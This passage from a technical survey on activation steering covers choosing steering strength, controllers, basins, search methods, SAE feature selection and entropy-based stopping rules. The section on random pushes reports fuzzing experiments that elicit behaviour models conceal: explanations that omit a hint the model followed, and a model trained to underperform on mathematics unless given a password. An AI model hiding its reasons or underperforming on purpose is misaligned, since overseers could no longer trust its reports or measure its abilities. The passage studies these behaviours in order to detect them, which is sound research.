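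Some measurements that take little compute can indicate that α is too high. The share of repeated three-word sequences correlated at −0.9 with the judge's fluency score, and output entropy is another possible warning sign. A check for the word "eiffel" was less useful and correlated at only 0.45 with the judge's concept score. The model could refer to the tower without naming it, and it sometimes misspelled the name.

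### Steering to a set level

Adding αv gives the same push to an activation that already expresses the concept strongly and to one that doesn't express it at all. A feedback controller, like a thermostat, measures the current level and corrects only the shortfall. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, apply this idea at every layer. They scale the steering vector to length 1, so that v · h measures how much of the concept the activation contains. The target level, or setpoint, is

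β* = λμ

where μ is the length of the average difference between examples with and without the concept at that layer, and λ is the strength setting chosen by the user. If the setpoint is 6, an activation that measures 5 needs a correction of 1, and one that measures 0 needs a correction of 6. The push at each layer is

push = (β* − v · h) Kv

The matrix K determines how the correction is spread over the activation's entries. If K were the identity matrix, the push would move the activation exactly to the setpoint. But each push changes what later layers receive, so Skifstad and colleagues compute K with the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering. It minimises the sum of two penalties, one on the squared distance from the target and one on the squared size of the pushes. The calculation runs backward from the last layer, so that the push at each layer takes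 into account how later layers will change it.

This requires the Jacobian of each layer, which would be very slow to compute for every prompt. Skifstad and colleagues therefore tested whether a layer's Jacobian stays similar across prompts, a property they call local linearity. For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they took 50 Jacobians from different inputs and compared their dominant directions on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was weaker in the middle ones, where even prompts on the same topic scored only about 0.5. K can therefore be computed once and reused, but only as an approximation. Feedback corrects some of the error because the edit at each layer depends on the actual activation there.

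To test how well λ controls a concept, they had models continue "Once upon a time" 500 times at each setting, and a judge counted the texts that contained the concept. Raising λ made the concept more common, at a rate that varied between concepts. The controller can also follow two setpoints at once. In a test with football and church, both concepts had the same λ:

| λ | Texts about football | Texts about church |
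| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 14% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 61% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 27% |
| 2.0 | 88% | 47% |
| 2.5 | 90% | 62% |

At λ = 2.5, at least 52% of the texts contain both concepts, since the two percentages add up to 152%. The football column levels off sooner than the log-odds formula suggests. If every increase of 0.5 in λ added as much to the log-odds as the first one did, football would reach 94% at λ = 1.5. However, the formula describes a single answer under a fixed push, while these percentages come from whole texts written under a varying push.

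The judge in this test looked only for the concept, so a high percentage does not show that the texts were good. Skifstad and colleagues did measure a cost in a test on toxic prompts, where they steered away from offensive language. They compared their controller with a simpler one that follows the same setpoints without using Jacobians. Besides toxicity, they measured the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, which drops when a model repeats itself. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

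| λ | Simpler: toxic texts | Simpler: distinct pairs | Linear-quadratic: toxic texts | Linear-quadratic: distinct pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 39.7% | 0.69 | 39.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 0.72 | 19.2% | 0.62 |
| 1.0 | 2.7% | 0.54 | 13.2% | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 7.6% | 0.61 |
| 2.0 | 0.3% | 0.19 | 3.7% | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | not tested | not tested | 1.3% | 0.55 |

Comparing the controllers at settings with similar diversity is fairer than comparing them on toxicity alone, because incoherent text is seldom offensive. The simpler controller had the lowest toxicity at λ = 2, with only 0.3% of texts toxic, but its output had become incoherent. At about 0.55 distinct pairs, 1.3% of the linear-quadratic controller's texts were toxic, against 2.7% for the simpler one. At λ = 0.5, the simpler controller was better on both measures, so the linear-quadratic controller seems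 to help mainly when the push is strong. It also slowed generation on this model from 47 to 34 tokens per second.

A related method chooses the push by the probability it should produce. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, train a linear classifier at each layer to recognise the language that the model is about to write. They then make the smallest edit that moves the activation into the region for the target language. If the classifier computes its log-odds as w · h, the smallest edit that brings the target language's probability up to p is

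δ = (ln(p / (1 − p)) − w · h) w / ‖w‖²

The user picks the probability p and the formula gives the strength of the push, which is the reverse of the log-odds account. An activation whose probability already exceeds p gets no push.

Michaelov and colleagues count a text as a success only if it is in the right language, fits the story it continues and is well-formed. For most of the eight models they tested, their method did at least as well as adding an average difference, and it needed much less tuning. The classifier's probability is only a stand-in for the language of the finished text, so they check the text separately.

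### Basins in activation space

The useful range of α may also depend on how later layers respond to an edited activation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence that a model's layers pull activations toward certain regions, called basins. Later layers largely undo a small push that leaves the activation in its original basin, but a push large enough to carry it over a barrier into another basin changes the model's behaviour.

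To find the basins, they took an activation x and traced a circle through it, centred on the origin. Every point on such a circle has the same length as x and differs only in direction. For a chosen direction u at right angles to x, the points are

x(θ) = ‖x‖ (u sin θ + x̂ cos θ)

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. They passed these points through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle θ changed. Slow movement means that the layers squeeze neighbouring activations together, as in a basin, and fast movement means that they spread them apart, as at a barrier.

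Finlayson and colleagues found that circles through two activations from real text usually crossed a barrier. For comparison, they made artificial activations by shuffling the values of each entry across real ones, and circles through two of these generally crossed no barrier. In the three models they tested, a random real pair had a higher barrier than a random artificial pair in 94% to over 99% of comparisons.

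To steer between languages, they averaged the layer-16 activations of Llama 3.1 8B on English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia pages and used the differences between the averages as directions. With these directions, they found a separate basin for each language, the largest being English. When they pushed English activations into the Chinese basin, the model's most likely next token changed to Chinese. This suggested choosing the push strength α separately for each activation, so that the activation lands at the lowest point of the Chinese basin. If the activation is already in that basin, the method applies no push.

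The table shows the average probability that the next token is Chinese, measured on 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. Finlayson and colleagues tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia text.

| Choice of α | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain difference between the averages | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| One tuned strength for all | 69.5% | 77.6% |
| Chosen per activation from the basins | 70.7% | 79.5% |
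| Best strength for each activation, found with hindsight | 73.2% | 80.3% |

Choosing α from the basins closed about a third of the gap between the tuned strength and the hindsight strength on Wikipedia, and about two thirds on other pages. The larger gain on unfamiliar text is encouraging because a tuned α is least reliable there. But the gains in probability are only one or two percentage points. On Wikipedia, the share of cases where the most likely token was Chinese rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, compared with 79.1% for the best possible α. The test also covers only the next token, so it doesn't measure whether the model would go on to write good Chinese.

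### Predicting failure from the first few tokens

To avoid generating and judging full answers at every strength, Fan and colleagues trained a classifier called SteerBoost to predict from an answer's first few tokens whether it will be under-steered, successful or over-steered.

For a given prompt and α, the steered model writes a few tokens. The unsteered model then processes the same text, so any difference in activations comes from the steering. SteerBoost compares the two models' activations at four of the first six new tokens and at seven layers, starting at the layer of the edit. Its measurements include how far the activation moves, how closely that movement follows v, and how both change from token to token. A large set of small decision trees turns these measurements into a prediction.

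Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on 120 concepts and held out the other 30. The table gives its macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, weights the three outcomes equally, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Type of steering vector | Concepts seen in training | Unseen concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average difference | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Linear classifier | 0.68–0.74 | 0.65–0.69 |

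Activations help the classifier most on unseen concepts. With average-difference vectors on Qwen3-1.7B, a classifier given only α and the vector's length scored 0.70 on familiar concepts and 0.56 on unseen ones, while the full classifier, which also used activations, scored 0.80 and 0.70. For these vectors, the first two tokens accounted for more than 75% of the full classifier's total feature importance, and the direction in which the activation moved was more informative than the distance.

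SteerBoost predicted over-steering most reliably. It identified 87 to 93% of over-steered answers, probably because strong pushes distort the activations in a recognisable way, and 68 to 77% of under-steered ones. Successes were the hardest to predict, and it misclassified 20 to 37% of them as under-steered. The early activations are therefore more useful for ruling out strengths that are too high than for distinguishing a sufficient push from one that is slightly too weak.

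SteerBoost shortens the search for the steering strength α by estimating the chance of success at each strength from a few tokens. The search then generates full answers only for the most promising strengths and stops when the judge accepts an answer. With at most 20 full answers per prompt and concept, it found a working α for about 98% as many cases as a search through all 45 strengths, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A simpler search, which starts at the lowest α and stops at the first success, needed about two and a half times as many tokens as the guided search.

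In these searches, a case counts as solved if the judge accepts any one of the answers. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a bad answer by mistake, so the true success rates of both the full and guided searches may be somewhat lower.

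## Searching for an intervention by trying random candidates

Searching for the steering strength α means finding one number. If the direction is also unknown, there are thousands to find, one for each entry of the activation. Gradient descent can find them when the score is a token's probability, but a judge's score provides no gradient. A program can instead search by trial and error. It proposes a candidate intervention, runs the model with it, scores the output and keeps the candidate if it beats the best so far. It then proposes another, often near the best, and repeats until it uses up its budget or some signal reaches a threshold.

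### Proposing the next candidate

Search methods differ mainly in how they use earlier candidates to choose new ones. Pure random search, also known as best-of-N, draws N candidates independently of one another, scores them all and keeps the best.

Hill climbing searches for improvements close to the best candidate so far. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes a version for image generators. The program draws a batch of candidates and makes the best one the centre. In each later round, it scores a new batch made by adding small random changes to the centre. Hill climbing can stop at a candidate that no small change improves, even when a better one exists farther away.

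Guided methods go further and estimate where good candidates are likely to be. One of them, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws candidates from a bell-shaped cloud. After each round, it moves the centre of the cloud, m, to a weighted average of the best candidates:

m_new = Σ c_k x_k

Here x_k is the k-th best candidate, and the weights c_k are positive and sum to 1. The method also adjusts the size of the cloud and stretches it along directions that have worked. This requires estimating a covariance matrix, which has about 8.4 million separate entries for an activation of 4,096 numbers but only 15 for a five-dimensional space. *Hyper-ES* (2026) points out that the estimate is meaningful only with enough candidates for the number of dimensions.

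Tree-structured Parzen estimation (TPE) is a form of Bayesian optimisation that suits small searches. It divides past trials into good and poor ones and proposes settings more typical of the good ones.

### Blind search in 4,096 dimensions

A push that is too long makes the output incoherent, so the search has to limit the length of its candidates. For a short push of a given length, the rise in the target token's logit is proportional to the cosine similarity between the push and the best direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the absolute cosine similarity between a random direction and the best one is typically about 0.012. The best of 1,000 random directions averages about 0.05, and the best of a million about 0.08. Reaching 0.1 would take more than 10 billion draws.

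Suppose a push in the best direction would raise the target token's logit by 5, taking its probability from 1% to 60%. A push of the same length that has a cosine of 0.05 with that direction would raise the logit by only 0.25, taking the probability to 1.3%. Over 99% of the second push's squared length lies in other directions, where it may do damage.

Hill climbing does better with the same number of runs because its gains accumulate. Suppose it runs 100 rounds, trying ten small random steps in each and keeping the best one. The best of ten has an average cosine of about 0.024 with the target direction. The kept steps add up along that direction and largely cancel in the others, so their sum reaches a cosine of about 0.23.

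That calculation assumes exact scores and a linear response, but a judge's scores are noisy. With 100 texts per candidate, the standard error can be several percentage points, far more than one small step is likely to gain.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, prove a result that sounds much more hopeful. Let a be the useful direction, and let every entry of a candidate be random with standard deviation σ. If the score responds linearly, the expected gain from the best of N candidates is about

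σ‖a‖√(2 ln N)

This formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so random search should work as well in a billion dimensions as in ten. Testing more candidates also doesn't increase the typical accidental movement along any unrelated direction. But a candidate's length is about σ times the square root of the number of dimensions, so in a large space the candidates are far too long for steering.

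Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also treat the case of a fixed length ρ. If all candidates lie in a subspace with r dimensions, the standard deviation of their gain is

ρ‖Pa‖ / √r

where Pa is the part of a that lies in the subspace. For the full activation space, √r is 64. If a lies entirely within a known ten-dimensional subspace, √r is about 3.2, and the best of 1,000 random directions in that subspace has a cosine of more than 0.8 with a.

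The researchers tested random search on changes to weights instead of activations. They added small sets of trainable weights to DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2, made the models forget a task, and searched for a weight change that would bring it back. For comparison, they used ordinary retraining to find a weight change that was known to work.

| Space searched | Dimensions | Share of the good change it contains | Gain from the best candidate |
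| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First ten retraining steps | 10 | about 77% | 0.165 |
| Whole retraining path | 16 | 100% | 0.134 |
| Whole path plus task directions | 32 | 100% | 0.055 |
| Task directions alone | 16 | about 15% | 0.023 |

The "task directions" are the main directions of the task's gradients just after the model forgot it. Adding them to the retraining path cut the gain by more than half, although the space still contained all of the good change. The smallest space did best, even though it missed about a quarter of that change. On a toy transformer with half a million weights, searching in all directions at once gained only 0.003, compared with 0.090 for the early retraining steps.

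Still, blind search over weights can work on larger models. Random changes to Qwen2.5-0.5B, combined by majority vote, raised accuracy by about 10 points on held-out questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set. The same procedure gave no improvement on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, where the response to small changes was not close to linear. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports tuning billions of weights with only 30 candidates per round. Such methods take many small steps, as hill climbing does, and a pretrained model may have many weight changes that improve a task. These results therefore don't show that a single random edit to the activations will make the model produce a chosen word.

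### What random pushes have done

The cosine argument assumes that only one direction produces the wanted behaviour. Many different edits may produce some behaviours, in which case random edits are more likely to work. Fuzzing relies on this possibility. It adds random noise to a model's weights or activations to see whether the outputs reveal something they normally don't.

One set of fuzzing experiments added random vectors at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt contained two-option multiplication questions in which a small square marked the right answer, except in the last question, where it marked the wrong one. The model usually chose the marked answer anyway, and its explanation usually didn't mention the square. With some random vectors, more of the 64 sampled explanations contained the words "square" and "mark". These words never appeared when the prompt had no squares,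 so they probably referred to the hint, though counting words can't establish whether an explanation was honest.

One model had been trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password, and noise was less useful on it. On 32 problems, noise gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the best of 100 vectors gave only a small improvement, which could be due to chance because there were so few problems.

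The same experiments compared noise with MELBO, a 2024 method that uses gradient descent to find vectors of a set length that change later activations as much as possible. MELBO needs no target behaviour, but its vectors brought out the truthful explanation more efficiently than noise did. In the original MELBO work, random vectors as long as the learned ones mostly reworded the unsteered text, if they changed it at all, though this was an impression from reading outputs, not a measured rate. Random vectors may need to be much longer to have an effect, and some in the Qwen experiments were about eight times as long as MELBO's.

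All these successes involved disrupting something the model was doing, such as hiding a reason or underperforming. Steering a story toward weddings with random vectors is probably harder, since it requires adding something specific.

Random vectors are more useful as a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives them the same length as the steering vector, so any extra effect of the steering vector must come from its direction. On a multilingual mathematics test in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors built for each language scored 65.87 and random vectors of matching length scored 62.43. Only the difference of 3.4 points is evidence for the chosen directions.

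### Searching a smaller space

If contrasting prompts have already supplied a direction, only the layer and the strength remain to be chosen. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) search for both in at most 50 trials. Each trial generates text at one layer and one of nine strengths, and a judge rates it. A model with 60 layers would have 540 combinations, so the search could try fewer than a tenth of them. With the same number of trials, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) found good settings more reliably than a regular grid did.

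Before the search began, Robertson and colleagues narrowed the choice of layers. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions, which gave 500 activation differences per layer. Steering at a layer is more likely to work if these differences point in similar directions at the last token of the prompt. They measured this agreement as the average cosine between all pairs of differences and restricted TPE to the 15 layers where it was highest. Across three model families, this reduced the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by 39.8% on average.

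Some concepts still required a long search because only a narrow range of layers and strengths worked. The search took longer when the direction of the difference between contrasting prompts varied from question to question (a correlation of 0.44), and the best score it found was also lower (−0.46). For these concepts, a single averaged vector fits the individual questions poorly, and a longer search over layers and strengths can't fix that.

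Steering at several layers at once multiplies the number of candidates again. A model with 32 layers has 4,960 possible sets of three. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that testing each layer alone and combining the best three does nearly as well as testing every set. Both procedures need the correct answers, so neither can choose layers for a question whose answer is unknown.

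Another way to shrink the space is to mix a few existing vectors. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, use the edit

h' = h + α₁v₁ + … + α_k v_k

and search only for the k multipliers. For reasoning tasks, they used five vectors for personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. This replaces a search over thousands of numbers with one over five, though it can only find directions that those five vectors can form.

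The search used Bayesian optimisation and a handful of examples from the task. Maximising accuracy on so few examples would risk overfitting, so Han and colleagues instead gave a candidate points for raising the probability of the right answer where the model had been wrong. They deducted more points for lowering the model's confidence where it had been right, and still more for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

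The average improvement was 8.2% over nine tasks and three models, but the gains were uneven. With Llama-3.1-8B, the code score rose from 59.1 to 72.3, while the social reasoning score rose only from 72.3 to 73.1. On Qwen-2.5-7B, contrastive activation addition reduced sycophancy more than the mixture did.

### Choosing among sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder replaces the continuous space of directions with a finite list, often of about 16,000 features. Judging 100 texts per feature would mean judging 1.6 million texts, so people usually choose a feature by its label. The label normally describes the texts that activate the feature, which may have little relation to the effect of amplifying it.

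Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate these two roles. They call a feature an input feature if it mainly detects certain tokens, and an output feature if amplifying it makes the expected tokens more likely. One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma-2 model responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it did nothing useful at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a "hair" feature at layer 22 produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

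Their output score predicts this from very little computation. They multiply the feature's output direction by the unembedding matrix and list the 20 tokens it favours most. They then amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked token from the list. With p as that token's probability, r as its rank and V as the size of the vocabulary, they calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

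The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. On a neutral prompt, P without amplification is close to zero, so one run per feature is enough. High scores were rare in the early layers and common in the late ones. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features.

Arad and colleagues first counted how often the 20 listed tokens appeared in steered text. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text for all features to between 1.1 and 1.4 for those scoring above 0.9. This is a weak test, because the output score already selects for the same tokens. AxBench, where a judge reads the text, is a better one. These are its scores for Gemma-2-9B, out of 2:

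| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Features as AxBench first tested them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to the original AxBench results. Filtering improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 over the same paper's unfiltered features. Those unfiltered features already scored higher than AxBench's, so something else in the setup must account for the rest of the improvement. Prompting still scored much higher than the filtered features.

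A rival rule from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, ignores which tokens become more likely. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its top token, using

ΔC = −log₂ p_top(amplified) + log₂ p_top(original)

If the top token's probability goes from 20% to 80%, ΔC is −2 bits. The rule ranks features by the size of the change in either direction. It tests groups of highly ranked features and keeps the best group for each autoencoder. The table shows the average steering scores over 30 autoencoders per model.

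| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average gain of 52.5% over the output score, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains, each measured against unselected features. Dividing the scores in the table gives gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, an average of about 30%. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and autoencoder type.

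The rule works without any information about the concept, perhaps because it removes the many features that hardly affect the output. It doesn't test whether the remaining features push toward the right concept, so the judge has to check that separately. Before selection, autoencoders with more interpretable features steered slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.30), but after selection the correlation was only 0.08 and could be zero.

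Both rules are better at rejecting features than at finding one for a given concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues averaged over only the selected features and their concepts, so part of the gain comes from leaving out concepts that are hard to steer. If the wedding feature fails the test, a user still has no way to steer toward weddings. Screening can also target side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses a feature's properties to predict how cleanly it will steer. The features selected this way steered more cleanly in new contexts, but the kind of side effect that improved varied by model.

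### Tuning a set of features, or one for each token

Choosing features and tuning their strengths can be separate steps. In *Optimized Semantic Steering via Sparse Autoencoder Adapters*, Farhang, Erickson and Yue had Claude Sonnet 4 read 24 example questions and describe ten ways of thinking that should help answer them. A text search then found the two features whose labels were closest to each description, which reduced 65,536 features to 20. TPE tuned the 20 strengths over 100 trials, with each trial scored on up to 500 training questions.

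Running the same optimisation on 20 random features shows how much of the improvement comes from tuning alone. On XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning, the chosen features did much better than the random ones on new questions. Settings tuned only on English also worked well in Portuguese and helped somewhat in Japanese and Chinese. On a test of logical inference, two of the three best settings beat the unsteered model. The gain on product reviews was small.

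*Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) trains a small network, called the policy, to pick one feature to amplify at each token, rather than fixing the features in advance. During training, features are drawn at random using probabilities set by the policy, and the model generates an answer with the chosen features amplified. The reward on a multiple-choice question is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second network, called the critic, predicts the reward, and training makes the policy more likely to repeat choices that earned more than predicted. After training, the policy picks the most probable feature at each token, so no further search is needed.

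To keep the policy from using the same few features everywhere, Cho and colleagues limit it to a short list of features at the start of each answer and add more as the text activates them. These are the results on Gemma-2-2B for two tests. One checks whether the model relies on a stereotype when the text doesn't give the answer. The other, HarmBench, checks whether it refuses harmful requests.

| Feature amplified at each token | Ambiguous questions | HarmBench |
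| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.2% | 41.5% |
| Random | 58.4% | 45.4% |
| Most active | 59.9% | 48.0% |
| Chosen by the policy | 65.9% | 49.1% |

The policy was clearly useful on the ambiguous questions. On HarmBench, amplifying whichever feature was already most active did almost as well as the policy. The unsteered HarmBench score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so the 7.7-point gain is uncertain.

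On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the policy raised accuracy from 52.1% to 55.4%. Much of the gain came from getting the model to give a valid answer, which was the easiest way to increase a reward that counted correct answers. In a separate comparison, restricting the output to the letters A to D gave 55.19% accuracy, compared with 55.55% for the policy.

The policy leaves a record of which feature it amplified at each token, but a feature's label doesn't always explain its effect. Amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" helped with a calculation about speed, while amplifying one for mathematical notation led to errors in some arithmetic.

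### Selection error

The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will look good by luck. If each useless candidate has a 1% chance of passing the test, the chance that at least one of 200 passes is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Useful candidates are often rare, which makes this worse. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and 80% of those that work pass the test. A search through 200 candidates will then find, on average, 0.16 that work and two that pass by luck, so only about 7% of the passing candidates work.

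The remedy is to test the survivors again on fresh prompts. If luck on the new prompts is independent of luck on the old ones, the chance that at least one useless candidate passes both tests is about 2%. About 86% of the candidates that pass both work. The search must not use the fresh prompts, because trying more candidates after seeing the results turns those prompts into training data. If fresh prompts are scarce, a stricter test also helps. To keep the overall chance of a lucky pass below 5% with 200 candidates, each candidate's chance must be no more than 0.025%.

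Selection also inflates the winning candidate's score. Suppose 200 candidates all produce text about weddings 30% of the time, and the search samples 100 texts from each. The highest-scoring candidate will score about 43%, but it will average 30% on fresh texts.

Hill climbing can overfit more than a single round of random search. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) analyses searches that learn from the data only by comparing candidates, which limits how much information they can extract. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates extracts at most about 10 bits, while 100 rounds of picking the best of ten can extract up to 332 bits with the same number of trials. Hill climbing makes faster progress, but the extra information lets it fit the quirks of its prompts much more closely.

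Steering studies guard against this to varying degrees. Robertson and colleagues build a vector from one set of questions and evaluate it on another, and Farhang and colleagues check their three best settings on separate validation and test questions. Wang, Hu and colleagues choose the strength on five instructions and score it on five others. However, they also keep the best group of features for each autoencoder, and if they chose that group by its scores on the second five instructions, the reported gains are somewhat too high. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a search tries every strength, the winning value may not work on new prompts.

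Testing on new prompts can't correct a mistake in the score. If a judge accepts text that merely repeats "wedding", a candidate that produces such text will pass on both old and new prompts. A longer search is more likely to find such a candidate.

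## Stopping the search when output entropy reaches a threshold

Output entropy takes little extra compute to use as a stopping signal for a random search, because every run of the model already produces the next-token probabilities. If the aim is to make the model write a particular word, a successful edit concentrates nearly all the probability on the target token, where before it was shared among several, so the entropy falls. But entropy can also fall when an edit fails, because the probability can concentrate on a different token.

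### The procedure

The search needs a prompt, a target token, a stopping threshold h and a limit on the number of candidates. It then runs as follows:

1. Run the model without an edit and record the target's probability.
2. Draw a candidate intervention, for instance by adding a small random change to the best edit so far.
3. Run the model with the candidate and compute the next-token probabilities and their entropy H.
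4. If the target's probability is higher than the best so far, keep the candidate as the new best. Otherwise discard it and go back to step 2.
5. If H ≤ h, stop and return the edit. Otherwise go back to step 2.

This search is hill climbing on the target's probability, stopping when the output entropy reaches the threshold h. No publication seems to describe exactly this search, and nobody has measured how often it succeeds, but each of its parts has been published. *Think Just Enough* (2025) ends a model's reasoning early when entropy is low enough, using the mean entropy of correct answers as its main threshold. One could similarly set h to the mean output entropy of edits already known to work. The most similar published method is probably *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which starts a Monte Carlo search on a block of text only if the entropy somewhere in it exceeds a threshold. However,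 it searches over wordings and does not edit activations.

### What a low entropy guarantees

If H ≤ h, at least one token has a probability of 2^−h or more. To see why, let p_max be the highest probability. Every token has p ≤ p_max, so −log₂ p is at least −log₂ p_max. Entropy is the average of −log₂ p, weighted by p, so it can't be lower than −log₂ p_max either:

h ≥ H ≥ −log₂ p_max, and therefore p_max ≥ 2^−h

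At a threshold of 0.8 bits, the top token has a probability of at least 0.57. For thresholds below 1 bit, treating all the other tokens as one gives a tighter bound. Merging them cannot raise the entropy, so H is at least the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p_max and 1 − p_max. For that entropy to be 0.8 bits or less, p_max must be at least about 0.76.

Neither bound identifies the top token. Suppose the next token can only be "mat", "sofa", "rug" or "roof", and the target is "roof".

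| | mat | sofa | rug | roof | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 bits |
| Edit A | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.62 bits |
| Edit B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.62 bits |

Both edits pass the entropy test with the same value because they produce the same four probabilities in a different order. Edit A makes the model write "roof" nine times in ten, while Edit B makes it write "mat", which was already the most likely word.

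Step 4 would reject edit B, because the probability of "roof" has dropped. But step 4 requires only some gain, and a target that starts low can gain a lot and still be less likely than a rival. In the earlier example, the target is at 1% and a rival at 50%. If a single third token has the other 49%, an edit that adds 5 to the target's logit and 3 to the rival's takes them to 12% and 84%. The search keeps this edit because the target's probability has risen twelvefold, and stops there because the entropy is down to 0.78 bits, even though the edit makes the model write the rival. If four such edits exist for every one that makes the model write the target, and the search is equally likely to find any of them first, it succeeds one time in five.

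The threshold may also be too easy to reach. In the Qwen3-8B measurements described earlier, about four fifths of the tokens in mathematical reasoning had entropy below roughly 1 bit without any steering. If the search begins at such a token, H may already be below h, and the first candidate that raises the target's probability from 0.001% to 0.002% ends the search. The prompt therefore has to end where the next token is uncertain.

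When the target is a concept, the rule can also fail to stop at an edit that works. Suppose an edit for weddings spreads all the probability evenly over eight suitable words, such as "bride", "vows" and "altar". The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so a search with a threshold of 0.8 bits carries on until its budget runs out. If the unsteered model had put a probability of 0.90 on an irrelevant word, this ideal edit would have raised the entropy. Adding up the eight words' probabilities before applying the test would fix this case, but the method works only for concepts that a word list can capture.

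### Edits that lower entropy without helping the target

Some directions in activation space seem to control how certain the model is. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) identifies directions that track how surprising the latest token was to the model. Steering toward low surprise lowered the output entropy, and steering toward high surprise raised it, although each test used only ten contexts. A random search that finds a low-surprise direction could therefore reach the entropy threshold with an edit unrelated to its target.

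Steering too strongly can also produce low entropy. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that as α becomes very large, the logits approach those that v would produce on its own, so the prompt no longer matters. This happens because the added vector αv outweighs everything else in the residual stream, and the rescaling before the output then removes its length. In tests on eleven models, a few tokens dominated the output at high strengths. At α = 200, with the models steered toward joy, the ten most likely tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". In some other cases, the most likely token was a punctuation mark.

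A search for the word "happiness" could therefore pass every test at the first token even if the edited model would write "happiness" after any prompt. Running the same edit on an unrelated prompt would reveal this. As α grows, the probability of most of the target concept's tokens also rises to a peak and then falls, so a larger α may make a chosen word less likely even though the concept as a whole becomes more likely.

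The same paper recommends almost the opposite of stopping at an entropy threshold. It treats the collapse of probability onto a few tokens as a sign of degeneration, and recommends searching only at strengths below that point. Within this range, it suggests making the concept as present as possible while keeping the loss of quality under a set limit. It measures this loss by cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the tokens of ordinary text, where p is the probability the steered model gives each token. When α is small, the increase in cross-entropy is roughly proportional to α², so halving α cuts the increase to about a quarter.

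### Stopping when entropy rises

A search can also stop when entropy gets too high. A program can raise α in small steps, generate some text at each step, and go back one step when the average entropy passes a limit. The reasoning is that gibberish is hard to predict, so a model producing it spreads its probability over many tokens.

*Selective Steering* (2026) uses a closely related limit, based on perplexity. It steers by rotating activations through a full circle in steps of 10 degrees, and flags any angle where perplexity exceeds 2.0 as unstable or collapsed. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average −log₂ p of the tokens in a text, so a value of 2.0 means an average of 1 bit per token. When a model samples from its own unmodified probabilities, this average approaches the average output entropy over many tokens. A limit of 1 bit would be too strict for less predictable text, such as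 a typical web page, so it makes more sense to set the limit relative to the unsteered model.

This test does not detect repetition. A model that writes "E E E E E" is nearly certain of each next token, so its perplexity approaches 1, the best possible score. *Selective Steering* therefore also counts repeated four-word sequences and checks how much a standard file compressor can shrink the text.

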